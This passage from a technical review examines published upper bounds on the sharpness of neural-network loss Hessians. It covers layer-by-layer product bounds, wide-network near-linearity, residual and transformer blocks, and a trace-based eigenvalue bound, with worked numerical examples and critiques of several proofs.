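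They then added batch normalisation to each convolutional layer. It subtracts each feature's batch mean and divides by √(variance + ε), where the constant ε prevents division by zero. This limits the size of the layer's output however large the input is, which should slow the growth of m_t. But batch normalisation can itself have a large Lipschitz constant, for which they prove a bound of 2/√ε. This bound is 20 for ε = 0.01 and 0.2 for ε = 100. Accordingly, batch normalisation raised the estimates of K and Λ for the whole network when ε was 0.01 and lowered both when ε was 100.

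In practice ε is usually tiny. The default in the software library PyTorch is 0.00001, which makes 2/√ε about 632. So at realistic settings this method does not support the common explanation that batch normalisation helps training by smoothing the loss. It does not refute that explanation either, because the operation is this steep only when a feature hardly varies across the batch, and a larger upper bound does not imply a larger curvature.

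### Ten weights in a row

Suppose a network multiplies its input, 1, by ten weights in turn, all equal to 2. The slope of the output in each weight is the product of the other nine, which is 2⁹ = 512. With squared loss the outer curvature is 1, so the norm of the Gauss–Newton term is the sum of the ten squared slopes:

10 · 4⁹ = 2,621,440.

If all the weights are 1, the same sum is 10. Doubling every weight has multiplied the curvature by 262,144.

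If the target is 1,024, the network fits it exactly and the Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton term. If the target is 1, the Hessian also includes the model-curvature term. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is then 1,023, and the second derivative of the output in any two different weights is 2⁸ = 256. The model-curvature term is therefore a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 1,023 · 256 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is nine times that entry, or 2,356,992. The corresponding eigenvector gives equal weight to all ten parameters, as does the top eigenvector of the Gauss–Newton term, so the top eigenvalues of the two terms add up to a sharpness of about 5 million.

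In a network with matrices instead of single weights, the response of the output to layer i is at most the product of the norms of the other layers and the norm of the input. The sum of the squares of these bounds over all layers bounds the squared response to all the weights. The ten-weight chain attains this product bound because the norm of a product of numbers equals the product of their norms. So any bound that uses only the norms of the layers must grow exponentially with depth.

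Roulet and Harchaoui's recursion does worse on this chain because it adds the layers' responses and then squares the sum. It gives K₁₀ = 10 · 512 = 5,120, whose square is about 26 million, ten times the true value. For any chain, adding before squaring loosens the bound by at most a factor equal to the depth. Their published algorithm also counts the size of each product twice, once for the layer's input and once for its weights, so m_t gains a factor of 2 at every layer. Its bound on the Gauss–Newton term is then about 2.7 × 10¹¹, more than 100,000 times the true value.

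### Why the product is usually too large

Multiplying the norms of two successive layers usually overestimates the norm of their product, because the layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but the true norm is 1 because together the layers leave every vector unchanged. Roulet and Harchaoui note that their bound is clearly loose when a function is composed with its inverse.

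The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the norm of their product. For example, if ten large n × n matrices are filled with independent normal random numbers of variance 1/n, each has norm close to 2, so the product bound is about 2^10 = 1,024. But the norm of the actual product is only about 5.3, and multiplying a typical vector by all ten matrices leaves its length roughly unchanged. The Gauss–Newton bound squares the product bound, so an overestimate by a factor of about 190 becomes one of about 37,000.

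Activation functions widen the gap. The product bound treats every ReLU unit as active, but in a random network about half of them are off for a given input, so each layer halves the squared length of a typical signal, in addition to any change from the weight matrices. Over ten layers, this reduces the squared length by a factor of about 1,000. With tanh, the recursion combines the maximum slope with the maximum second derivative, which never occur at the same point. The slope reaches its maximum of 1 only at zero, where the second derivative is zero, and the second derivative is largest in magnitude near ±0.66, where the slope is two thirds.

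The training loss also averages over examples, whose directions of greatest curvature differ. Suppose the gradients of the network's output on 100 examples all have length G and are perpendicular to one another. With squared loss, each example's Gauss–Newton term has norm G², so a bound based on the worst example gives G². The average of these terms has norm G²/100, because only one example contributes curvature in each gradient direction.

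Finally, training may never reach the weights where the Hessian norm is largest. For the two-weight network, the constant 3R² + 1 comes from the corner (R, −R), where the loss is ½(R² + 1)². When R = 10, this loss is about 5,100, so a run that starts with a loss of 0.5 and never increases it cannot reach that corner, although a smoothness constant for the whole square must still cover it.

### A formula for fully connected classifiers

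Kiselev and Grabovoy (2024), in *Unraveling the Hessian*, applied the product bound to fully connected ReLU classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Let D be the number of layers, C the largest norm of an input and w a limit on the spectral norm of every weight matrix. Their bound for a single example is

√2 · D C² w²ᴰ + √2 · w²(w²ᴰ − 1)/(w² − 1),

where the second part allows for biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. They square the responses of the layers before adding them, which avoids the extra factor of depth. The √2 is their limit on the outer curvature. Since the sharp limit for softmax is ½, the formula could be smaller by a factor of 2.8.

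As a Hessian bound, the formula covers only the Gauss–Newton term, because Kiselev and Grabovoy drop the model-curvature term as an approximation. It also contains one weight factor too many. The response to a layer's weights involves the other D − 1 matrices, so the leading power should be w²⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾, which matches the 4⁹ of the ten-weight chain. The extra factor is harmless if w is at least 1, but below 1 it can make the formula smaller than the Hessian's norm. For a one-layer classifier with two classes and all weights zero, the formula gives 0, while the norm is ‖x‖²/2.

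Kiselev and Grabovoy rely on small values of w to defend the bound. If no weight exceeds M in absolute value and each layer has h units, then w is at most hM, and the leading part grows like D(hM)²ᴰ. They argue that the weights of wide layers are so small that hM is probably below 1. But PyTorch's default initialisation draws the weights of a layer with h inputs from the range ±1/√h, which makes hM equal to √h, or 8 for a width of 64. The spectral norm of such a matrix is about 1.15, so replacing w by hM loosens the bound by a further factor of about 7 per layer, before squaring.

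They wanted the bound in order to study how much the average loss changes when the training set grows from k examples to k + 1. Near a point that minimises both losses, a second-order expansion bounds the change by a constant divided by k + 1, where the constant depends on the Hessian bound. They hope such results will help decide when a training set is large enough. In tests on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the change shrank as the training set grew. It was smaller for wider networks and slightly larger for deeper ones.

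These tests provide little evidence about the Hessian bound. Adding one example to a set of k changes the average loss by exactly the new example's loss minus the old average, all divided by k + 1. If the individual losses are bounded, this change must shrink at least as fast as 1/k, whatever the curvature is.

### Residual networks with scaled layers

A residual network adds a correction to the input of each layer instead of replacing it. Cont, Rossier and Xu (2023), in *Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks*, study the form

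h_k = h_{k−1} + D^(−1/2) σ(A_k h_{k−1}),

where D is the depth and σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh. They assume that every weight matrix A_k has Frobenius norm at most c/√D. For squared loss, with inputs and targets of norm 1, they bound the spectral norm of the full loss Hessian by

5d · e^(4.3c),

where d is the width of the layers. The depth does not appear.

The factor 1/√D in front of the correction and the limit c/√D on the weights together make each correction at most c/D times as long as the layer's input. One layer can therefore stretch a vector by at most 1 + c/D, and D layers by at most (1 + c/D)ᴰ, which never exceeds eᶜ. For c = 1 this product is 2.59 with ten layers and 2.717 with a thousand. The Gauss–Newton term also adds up D squared responses, one per layer, but each carries a factor of 1/D from the scaling of the corrections. The sum is at most e^(4.2c). (The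 published proof bounds this term by the square root of its trace, which is invalid when the norm exceeds 1. The direct calculation here fills that gap.)

The result depends on corrections that shrink as the network gets deeper. Without the two factors of 1/√D, each layer could stretch a vector by a factor of 1 + c, and ten layers with c = 1 would again give 1,024. Even with these factors, the bound is exponential in c. For a width of 100, it is about 37,000 at c = 1 and 2.7 million at c = 2.

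Cont and colleagues prove that training keeps the weights this small under strict conditions, which include nearly perpendicular inputs, a small initial loss and small initial weights. The learning rate must also be at most e^(−10.5c)/(160Nd), where N is the number of training examples. This limit does not fall with depth, but for c = 1, N = 10 and d = 100 it is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In their experiments on networks with 16 to 1,024 layers, the sum of the squared weight norms over all layers settled at a level that did not grow with depth, which is consistent with norms of order 1/√D. However, that sum describes only an average layer, and the proof requires the limit on weight norms to hold for every layer.

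### Curvature in the inputs

Some papers on "the Hessian of a neural network" differentiate with respect to the input and keep the weights fixed, so their Hessian doesn't measure the curvature of the loss in the weights. The ten-weight chain computes 1,024x, which is linear in x, so its second derivative in the input is zero, while its loss Hessian in the weights has a norm in the millions. For the single unit tanh(wx), the second derivative is w² tanh″(wx) in the input and x² tanh″(wx) in the weight. At w = 10 and x = 0.1, these are about 64 and 0.0064 in absolute value.

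Bounds on the input Hessian can certify robustness, meaning that no small change to an input can alter the network's decision. Let J be the score of the chosen class minus the score of its nearest rival. If J has gradient norm G at the given input and its input Hessian has norm at most B nearby, a change of length r leaves J at or above

J − Gr − ½Br².

With J = 1, G = 2 and B = 4, this stays positive for every r below 0.366, so no change shorter than that can make the rival win. The calculation does not determine a safe learning rate.

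The same rule of composition applies, with the weights now treated as constants, and it gives the same loose products. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, tighten them by separating each activation function into a straight line and a remainder. If the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, then σ(z) − z/2 has slopes between −½ and ½. The straight part passes through the exact product of the weight matrices, so a two-layer network has a Lipschitz constant of at most

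½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ½‖W₂W₁‖.

For the pair of layers that multiply by 10 and 0.1 and then by 0.1 and 10, this gives 50.5 instead of 100.

Restricting the inputs helps more. If the input to every tanh unit stays within ±0.32, each unit's slope lies between 0.9 and 1. Subtracting a line of slope 0.95 then leaves a remainder whose slope is at most 0.05 in magnitude, and the bound falls to 0.05 · 100 + 0.95 · 1 = 5.95. Sharifi and Fazlyab use such slope bounds in their algorithm for the input Hessian. When the set of inputs is too large for a useful bound, they split it into smaller pieces and bound each one.

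This refinement is easy to compute when the weights are fixed, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is then a single number. A smoothness constant for training, however, has to cover every product of weight matrices in a region of parameter space, including products in which the layers' top singular directions align.

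## The case that width makes curvature small

The layer-by-layer bounds of the previous section depend on the norms of the weight matrices and do not improve as layers get wider. Liu, Zhu and Belkin's *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) proves a bound that shrinks with width, for the Hessian of the model's output rather than of the loss, in networks with random initial weights. If every hidden layer has at least m units and the output layer is linear, the spectral norm of this Hessian falls roughly as 1/√m, while the norm of the output's gradient stays of order one. A very wide network is therefore almost a linear function of its weights near their initial values. Its loss does not become flat, because the Gauss–Newton term of the loss Hessian depends on the output's first derivatives, which do not shrink with width.

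### One hidden layer

Take a network with a single input x, m hidden units and output

f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢx),

where φ is a smooth activation function and each output weight vᵢ is a constant, either 1 or −1. Training adjusts only the hidden weights wᵢ, which start as independent normal random numbers of variance 1. The factor 1/√m keeps the output of order one, because m terms with random signs add up to about √m. Differentiating once and then twice gives

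∂f/∂wᵢ = vᵢ φ′(wᵢx) x/√m and ∂²f/∂wᵢ² = vᵢ φ″(wᵢx) x²/√m.

Each weight appears in only one term of the sum, so the second derivative with respect to any two different weights is zero. The Hessian of f is therefore diagonal, and its spectral norm is its largest absolute entry. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, so for tanh the norm is at most 0.77x²/√m. With x = 1 and m = 10,000, this bound is 0.0077.

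The gradient does not shrink in the same way, because its squared norm sums the squares of all m entries instead of taking only the largest. Each square is of order 1/m, so the sum is of order one. For tanh with x = 1, the sum approaches 0.46 as m grows.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin argue that wide networks stay nearly linear over the distance they move in training because the Hessian is small, and reject the common explanation that the weights barely move. Each weight does move by only about 1/√m, but the second-order term of the Taylor expansion depends on the Euclidean length of the whole step, which does not shrink with width. In the example, the gradient norm never exceeds 1, so changing the output by 1 requires a step of length at least 1, regardless of the number of weights.

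### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, weights interact within and between layers, so the Hessian is no longer diagonal. Let αₖ be the output of unit k in some hidden layer. By the chain rule, the curvature of these units contributes

Σₖ (∂f/∂αₖ) ∇²αₖ

to the Hessian of f. For any two directions a and b of length 1, the size of this contribution is at most

maxₖ |∂f/∂αₖ| · Σₖ |aᵀ(∇²αₖ)b|.

The first factor is the maximum norm of the vector ∂f/∂α. In the one-hidden-layer network, the entries of this vector are vₖ/√m, so its maximum norm is 1/√m, although its Euclidean norm is 1. The second factor does not grow with width. In the same network it is at most 0.77x² Σ|aₖbₖ|, and the sum is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

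Liu, Zhu and Belkin show that the same holds at every layer of a deeper network with random weights. Each layer's influence on the output is spread over all its units, so the maximum norm of ∂f/∂α is of order 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors. The size of the gradient depends instead on the Euclidean norm of ∂f/∂α, which stays of order one. Training the output weights as well adds another term, also of order 1/√m. In the small network, the second derivative in vᵢ and wᵢ is φ′(wᵢx)x/√m.

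The result holds with high probability throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the random starting point. It covers residual networks and also convolutional networks, where the number of channels counts as the width. Here m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

### The loss keeps its curvature

Suppose the one-hidden-layer network has a single training example, with x = 1 and loss ½(f − y)². The Gauss–Newton term has norm ‖∇f‖², which is about 0.46 for tanh. The model-curvature term has norm at most 0.77|f − y|/√m. If the error f − y is 1, widening the network from 100 units to a million lowers this bound from 0.077 to 0.00077, but the sharpness stays near 0.46. The largest stable learning rate is therefore about 2/0.46, or 4.3, at every large width.

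With n training examples and squared loss, the norm of the Gauss–Newton term is the largest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix, divided by n. The entry of this matrix for examples i and j is the inner product of the output's gradients on those two examples. It is a table of values of the tangent kernel,

K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how training on one input affects the output on another. A small gradient step on input z changes f(x) by about −ηsK(x, z), where η is the learning rate and s is the slope of the loss in the output f(z).

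Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found in 2018 that the tangent kernel of certain very wide networks hardly changes during training. Liu, Zhu and Belkin attribute this to the small Hessian. If the Hessian of f has norm at most ε within distance R of the initial weights, each gradient changes by at most εR. If the gradients in this region also have norm at most G, the kernel changes by at most 2GεR. In the example with m = 10,000, this bound is 0.015 for R = 1. Liu, Zhu and Belkin also show that the kernel is exactly constant only if the model is linear in its weights.

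For squared loss, a constant kernel fixes the Gauss–Newton norm, so sharpness hardly changes during training in this limit. In many practical networks sharpness rises, which is a sign that they are not in this limit.

### From a small Hessian to a small loss

The descent lemma guarantees a small gradient but not a small loss. A nearly constant kernel can close this gap, by an argument that Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022) use in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*. Let the loss be L = ½Σrᵢ², where rᵢ is the error on example i. Its gradient is Σrᵢ∇fᵢ, so

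‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr ≥ λ_min‖r‖² = 2λ_min L,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If λ_min is positive, the gradient cannot vanish until the loss is zero. If Λ is a smoothness constant and the learning rate is 1/Λ, the descent lemma then implies that each step removes at least a fraction λ_min/Λ of the current loss. If λ_min = 0.1 and Λ = 10, the loss falls by at least 1 per cent per step.

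The width result is needed to keep λ_min positive throughout training. If λ_min is positive at the start and the Hessian of f is small enough, λ_min stays positive in the whole ball. A separate proof is needed that λ_min is positive at the start. For their general class of networks, Zhu and colleagues give one only for a single training example, and under extra assumptions.

### How the bound depends on depth

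The constant in front of 1/√m can cancel the benefit of width. Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations*, put the constant of Liu, Zhu and Belkin at order R³ᴸ, up to logarithmic factors, for a network with L hidden layers. With R = 2 and L = 10, R³ᴸ is about a billion, so the width would have to exceed 10¹⁸ for the bound to fall below 1.

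Banerjee and colleagues prove a bound of c_H/√m in which c_H is a polynomial in L multiplied by 1 + γ²ᴸ, where

γ = σ₁ + ρ/√m.

Each layer multiplies its input by W/√m, where W is its weight matrix. At the start of training, the spectral norm of W/√m is roughly σ₁, and ρ is the furthest W may then move in spectral norm. So γ = σ₁ + ρ/√m limits how much a layer can stretch its input, and γᴸ is the product bound of the previous section. If σ₁ is at most 1 − ρ/√m, then γ is at most 1 and the constant grows only polynomially with depth. A slightly larger σ₁ has little effect. With m = 10,000, L = 20, ρ = 1 and σ₁ = 1, γ²ᴸ is 1.01⁴⁰, or about 1.5, but with σ₁ = 1.5 it is about 14 million.

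The bound from Banerjee and colleagues also covers a larger region. Liu, Zhu and Belkin let the whole weight vector move a fixed Euclidean distance R, while Banerjee and colleagues let every hidden weight matrix move by ρ in spectral norm. A change to one matrix whose singular values all equal ρ has Euclidean length ρ√m, or 100ρ at a width of 10,000. The radius ρ can be almost as large as √m.

Even a polynomial c_H can be large. For tanh with γ = 1 and output weights allowed to move a distance of 1, the published formula gives a c_H of about 30,000 for 20 layers, so the bound on the model's Hessian is about 300 at a width of 10,000.

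The condition on σ₁ also makes the signal shrink with depth. A large random square matrix with spectral norm 1 roughly halves the length of a typical vector, and tanh never lengthens it, so over 20 layers the signal shrinks by a factor of at least a million and the output hardly changes with the input. The output weights also start with a total norm of 1, compared with about √m in Liu, Zhu and Belkin's network. The derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden weights are then at most of order 1/√m, so only the output weights can keep the gradient norm of order one.

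Banerjee and colleagues use their bound to prove convergence without a condition on λ_min. A function is strongly convex if its upward curvature exceeds some positive number in every direction. The loss of a network with more weights than training examples typically lacks this property, because its Gauss–Newton term is zero in many directions. Restricted strong convexity requires it only for certain steps, here those whose direction u has a cosine of at least q, in absolute value, with the average output gradient ḡ over the training examples. For the loss (f − y)², averaged over examples, the Gauss–Newton curvature along such a direction is

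2 · average of (∇fᵢ · u)² ≥ 2(ḡ · u)² ≥ 2q²‖ḡ‖².

The model's curvature can reduce this by at most a constant divided by √m, so the loss curves upward along these steps if ‖ḡ‖² exceeds a threshold of order 1/√m.

This condition can hold where the kernel argument fails. For example, if two training examples have the same input, λ_min is zero, but ḡ need not be small. In tests with three-layer tanh networks on 512 images from each of three standard datasets, the smallest value of ‖ḡ‖ during training rose with width. But the learning rates were small enough to keep the kernel nearly constant, so the tests provide little evidence about training outside that regime. The main theorem also assumes that the weights stay in the region, and only an informal argument about small learning rates supports this assumption.

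The same paper gives the loss a smoothness constant of 2G² plus a term of order 1/√m, where G bounds the norm of the output's gradient and m is the width. Only the second term shrinks as the width grows.

### Other architectures

The proof for standard networks requires layers of comparable width. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to any network whose connections form no loops, including networks with randomly missing connections. They define the width m as the smallest number of inputs to any unit beyond the first layer, and assume that the largest such number is at most a fixed power of m. They treat the Hessian as a sum of matrices multiplied by independent normal weights. The spectral norm of such a sum is usually much smaller than the sum of the terms' norms, because the weights' random signs make the terms partly cancel.

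Their bound is of order (log m + R)^(L²)/√m. With L = 3, R = 1 and a hidden constant of 1, it does not fall below 1 until m is about 10³⁴, so it is useless at ordinary widths. Their experiment did show roughly the 1/√m rate at ordinary widths. They trained a densely connected three-layer network, with half its connections removed at random, on ten images, and the relative change in the tangent kernel fell at about that rate as the width increased from 2 to 4,096.

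Wu, Chrysos and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*, prove a 1/√m bound for a transformer with one attention layer. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens from the inner product of two vectors of length m, and softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging the tokens. The original transformer divides the inner products by √m, but the theorem requires dividing them by m. With independent random weights, a typical inner product is of order √m, so at m = 10,000 the scores are of order 0.01 instead of 1, and softmax averages the tokens with nearly equal weights.

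Wu and colleagues also compared the two scalings in training on images of handwritten digits. They performed similarly at a width of 16, but dividing by m made training extremely slow at a width of 16,384. The model also contains a ReLU layer, so the Hessian bound leaves out the jumps in the gradient at the ReLU's kinks.

### Where near-linearity fails

If the network applies a nonlinear function ψ to its final output, the Hessian of ψ(f) is

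ψ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ + ψ′(f) ∇²f.

The Hessian of ψ(f) splits into the same two terms as the loss Hessian, with ψ in place of the outer loss. The second term vanishes as width grows, but the first has norm |ψ″(f)| · ‖∇f‖², which stays of order one. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, notes that any smooth ψ with a non-zero second derivative prevents near-linearity at any width.

For a classifier, the result therefore applies to the scores but not to the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Liu, Zhu and Belkin compared the two in a network with one hidden layer, trained on 60 synthetic points. As the width rose from 30 to a million, the tangent kernel of the scores became almost constant during training, while the kernel of the probabilities still changed substantially. Both kernels come from the same weights, so small weight changes cannot explain why only one of them is nearly constant.

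A narrow layer has a similar effect. Liu, Zhu and Belkin analyse a network with three hidden layers in which the middle layer is a single unit. All m units in the third layer depend on that one unit, so m second derivatives of order 1/√m, with random signs, add up to order one. They prove that the norm of the Hessian is likely to stay above a positive constant however wide the other layers are. In an experiment where the other layers had 10,000 units, the change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width. Zhu and colleagues show that a few units with few inputs don't have this effect if the other units vastly outnumber them.

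Networks can train well without being nearly linear. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that gradient descent with a small learning rate drives the squared loss to zero at an exponential rate even when ψ is nonlinear, provided that the slope of ψ stays away from zero and the network is wide enough. The proof requires λ_min to stay positive along the path, but the kernel can change a great deal during training.

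### Scalings that let features change

In the one-hidden-layer network, each weight moves by about 1/√m, so each hidden unit's output changes by a similarly small amount. The network fits the data by slightly adjusting the random features it starts with. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves that at infinite width, the inner products between the hidden representations of different inputs do not change during training. Pretraining is useless in this limit, because fine-tuning a pretrained network is no different from fine-tuning a randomly initialized one.

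Yang and Hu (2020) proposed the maximal update parametrisation in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. It scales weights and learning rates so that every layer's features change as much as possible without the outputs diverging. In the one-hidden-layer example, dividing the sum by m instead of √m and making the learning rate proportional to m moves each weight by an amount of order one, so the features change.

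The Hessian bound still holds after this change and tightens to 0.77x²/m. But the gradient norm also falls, to order 1/√m, so the weights must move a distance of order √m to change the output by 1. Over that distance, the second-order term is of order (1/m) · (√m)² = 1, so the linear approximation fails.

A fairer test of near-linearity compares the Hessian with the gradient. Removing an error |f − y| takes a step of length about |f − y|/‖∇f‖. The relative change in the gradient over this step is at most about

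|f − y| · ‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖²,

a ratio that Liu, Zhu and Belkin take from earlier work by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach. The table gives its values for tanh with m = 10,000, x = 1 and an error of 1.

| Scaling | Squared gradient norm | Limit on the model Hessian's norm | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum divided by √m | 0.46 | 0.0077 | 0.017 |
| Same network, with each weight stored as wᵢ/√m | 4,600 | 77 | 0.017 |
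| Sum divided by m | 0.000046 | 0.000077 | 1.7 |

The second row corresponds to LeCun initialisation, a common choice that makes the initial weights smaller instead of dividing each layer's sum by √m. Liu, Zhu and Belkin show that this change multiplies the tangent kernel and the Hessian by the same factor of m. The norm of the model's Hessian then grows with width, as √m, although the network is as close to linear as before. In the third row the Hessian is smallest, but the network is no longer close to linear.

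Under the third scaling, the Gauss–Newton and model-curvature terms of the loss Hessian are both of order 1/m, so large width no longer justifies dropping the model-curvature term. The small sharpness does not leave room for larger steps either, because the learning rate already grows in proportion to m.

The bound of Banerjee and colleagues holds in a region large enough for features to change, since W/√m may change by an amount of order one. It does not imply a constant kernel there, because the weights can move a distance of order √m or more. Scalings other than the maximal update parametrisation also behave this way. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes one in which the signals beyond the first layer vanish at the start of training, yet every layer can learn features after the first gradient step.

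Most practical networks still use the standard scaling. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), this scaling leads to a constant kernel at infinite width if the learning rate is small enough, but practical networks have finite width and usually train with larger learning rates. Wu and colleagues observed an intermediate case in a small transformer with the usual division by √m and widths up to 4,000. The kernel changed rapidly early in training and then settled, and it was more stable in wider networks.

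## Bounds derived for transformers and small classifiers

Measuring sharpness doesn't show what causes it, so some researchers look for explicit formulas for the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, or for an upper bound on it, in terms of the weights, the architecture and the training data. An exact formula shows directly how these factors affect sharpness, but a bound is harder to interpret because a change that raises the bound may leave the sharpness unchanged or even lower it.

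### The transformer block

A transformer block receives a sequence of L tokens, each a vector of d numbers, as the rows of a matrix X. Its attention layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens,

A = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_K),

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights, d_K is their number of columns, and softmax acts on each row. The layer's output is AXW_V, so each token receives a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by the value weights W_V. The block adds this output to X and applies LayerNorm, which subtracts from each token the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. A feed-forward ReLU network with weights W₁ and W₂ processes the result, and the block adds and normalises once more. Because normalisation follows each addition, this design is called post-norm.

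In 2024, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh derived the loss Hessian of a single self-attention layer and found that the query, key and value weights differ sharply in curvature. Petrov and colleagues extended their formulas to the whole post-norm transformer block with one attention head. The block's five weight matrices divide the Hessian into 25 smaller matrices, one for each ordered pair, and Petrov and colleagues bounded each one using the triangle inequality and products of norms, as in the layer-by-layer method. The norm of the full Hessian is then at most five times the largest of the 25 bounds.

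For the attention layer alone, their theorem gives bounds that grow with a power of the input norm ‖X‖. The power is six for pairs of query and key weights, five for either of these paired with the value weights, and four for the value weights alone. The constants in the proof, which assume squared loss, give six, four and two instead. This second set follows from counting how often X appears in each derivative. The output AXW_V is linear in W_V, so its derivative in W_V contains X once, apart from the effect of X on A. The query weights act through the scores, which contain X twice, and the resulting change in A multiplies X again, so the derivative in W_Q contains X three times. The Gauss–Newton term multiplies two derivatives, which gives the powers 3 + 3, 3 + 1 and 1 + 1.

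From the sixth power, Petrov and colleagues infer that normalising the input before attention is crucial for stable curvature. But the actual curvature need not grow this way. Take two tokens, x and −x, each a single number, and let the three attention weights be single numbers q, k and v. The first token's output is then

v x tanh(qkx²).

With squared loss on this output, the Gauss–Newton curvature in each weight is the squared derivative of the output. At q = k = v = 1 it takes these values:

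| x | Curvature in the query weight | Curvature in the value weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.00012 | 4.0 |

Doubling x from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the query curvature by 57, close to the 2⁶ = 64 that a sixth power would give. Doubling it from 1 to 2 divides the query curvature by about 1,500, because at x = 2 softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token and a small change in q has almost no effect. The value weight then accounts for nearly all the curvature, although its bound has the lowest power.

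Petrov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small image classifier with one transformer block, trained on handwritten digits. The Hessian entries for pairs of value weights were the largest before and after training, while the Hessian's overall scale rose. They take this to confirm that the powers in their theorem identify the main sources of curvature. However, the theorem gives the value weights the lowest power, so the powers alone would suggest the opposite ranking for large inputs.

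### Long sequences and LayerNorm

Several terms of the attention bound contain a factor of 1/L³, and Petrov and colleagues suggest that curvature may therefore fall naturally in very long sequences. One problem with this reading is that ‖X‖ also depends on L. In a stack of post-norm blocks, each block after the first receives tokens that LayerNorm has scaled to length √d, leaving aside its learned scale and shift. The squared singular values of X then add up to Ld, and at most min(L, d) of them are non-zero, so the largest, ‖X‖², is at least L. ‖X‖⁶ is therefore at least L³, which cancels the factor of 1/L³.

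The proof also takes part of this factor from a formula that holds only when every token attends equally to all L tokens, which gives the derivative of softmax a norm of 1/L. If a token divides its attention equally between two tokens and ignores the rest, the norm is ½ for any L. For L = 1,000, that is 500 times the value used in the proof, and the Gauss–Newton term squares the norm. The published inequality is therefore not a valid bound for concentrated attention unless ½ replaces 1/L.

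For the value weights the bound errs in the other direction. Squared loss, averaged over all Ld output entries, gives their part of the Hessian a norm of

(2/(Ld)) · ‖AX‖².

Each row of AX is a weighted average of token vectors of length √d, so its length is at most √d. The squared norm of AX is therefore at most Ld, and the curvature is at most 2. The proof instead bounds ‖A‖ by L, the value it would have if all L² attention weights equaled 1, and obtains 2L‖X‖²/d. With L = 1,000 and d = 512, this bound is at least 3,900 and can reach 2 million.

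LayerNorm adds a dependence on the spread of each token's entries. Let σ be the smallest standard deviation of any token. Petrov and colleagues bound the norm of LayerNorm's derivative by

1/σ + ‖X‖²/(√d σ³),

and their bound on its second derivative contains a term proportional to ‖X‖³/σ⁵. They conclude that the Hessian is sensitive to a collapse in variance. This is correct, since a token whose entries are nearly equal makes LayerNorm very steep. A direct calculation shows how steep. LayerNorm ignores any change that shifts all of a token's entries equally or rescales their deviations from the mean, and it divides all other small changes by the standard deviation. For tokens with three or more entries, the norm of its derivative is therefore exactly 1/σ.

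The extra term can make the bound very loose. For 100 tokens with 100 entries each, mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true norm is 1, but ‖X‖² lies between 100 and 10,000, so the bound lies between 11 and 1,001. A change in the attention weights passes through both LayerNorms of the block, and the Gauss–Newton term multiplies two such changes. If both LayerNorms have inputs like these, the extra term alone inflates the bound by a factor of at least 11⁴, or about 15,000.

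The feed-forward network has a simpler structure. The first LayerNorm fixes the norm of its input tokens, so that norm no longer depends on ‖X‖. Away from the ReLU kinks, the feed-forward output is linear in W₁ and in W₂ separately, so its only non-zero second derivatives in these weights are the mixed ones. The second LayerNorm adds further curvature. As with other ReLU networks, the formulas omit the jumps in the gradient at the kinks.

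Petrov and colleagues tested their derivative formulas against automatic differentiation. The relative errors were about 10⁻⁷ for LayerNorm and for the full block, and below 10⁻¹⁵ for the feed-forward network. For the full Hessian, they took the model-curvature term from automatic differentiation, so that check is not fully independent. On small synthetic inputs, some of the formulas ran up to 444 times faster than automatic differentiation. They did not compare the bound with a measured spectral norm, so the tests don't show how tight it is, but the calculations above suggest that it is very loose at ordinary sizes.

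### A bound from two traces

Multiplying norms is not the only way to get an explicit bound. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, use an inequality from 1980 that needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the eigenvalues. For a Hessian with D eigenvalues, the largest is at most

μ + √(D − 1) · σ.

To see why, suppose the largest eigenvalue exceeds the mean by t. The deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the other D − 1 deviations add up to −t, and their squares add up to at least t²/(D − 1). All D squared deviations therefore add up to at least t² · D/(D − 1). This sum equals Dσ², so t is at most √(D − 1) · σ.

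The advantage is that one can find μ and σ without solving for any eigenvalue. The trace of H² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so

μ = tr(H)/D and σ² = tr(H²)/D − μ².

If H has eigenvalues 10, 1, 0 and 0, then tr(H) = 11 and tr(H²) = 101. Hence μ = 2.75 and σ = 4.206, and the Wolkowicz–Styan bound is 2.75 + √3 · 4.206 = 10.03. The Frobenius norm, √tr(H²), is a slightly weaker bound, at 10.05. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the Wolkowicz–Styan bound never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

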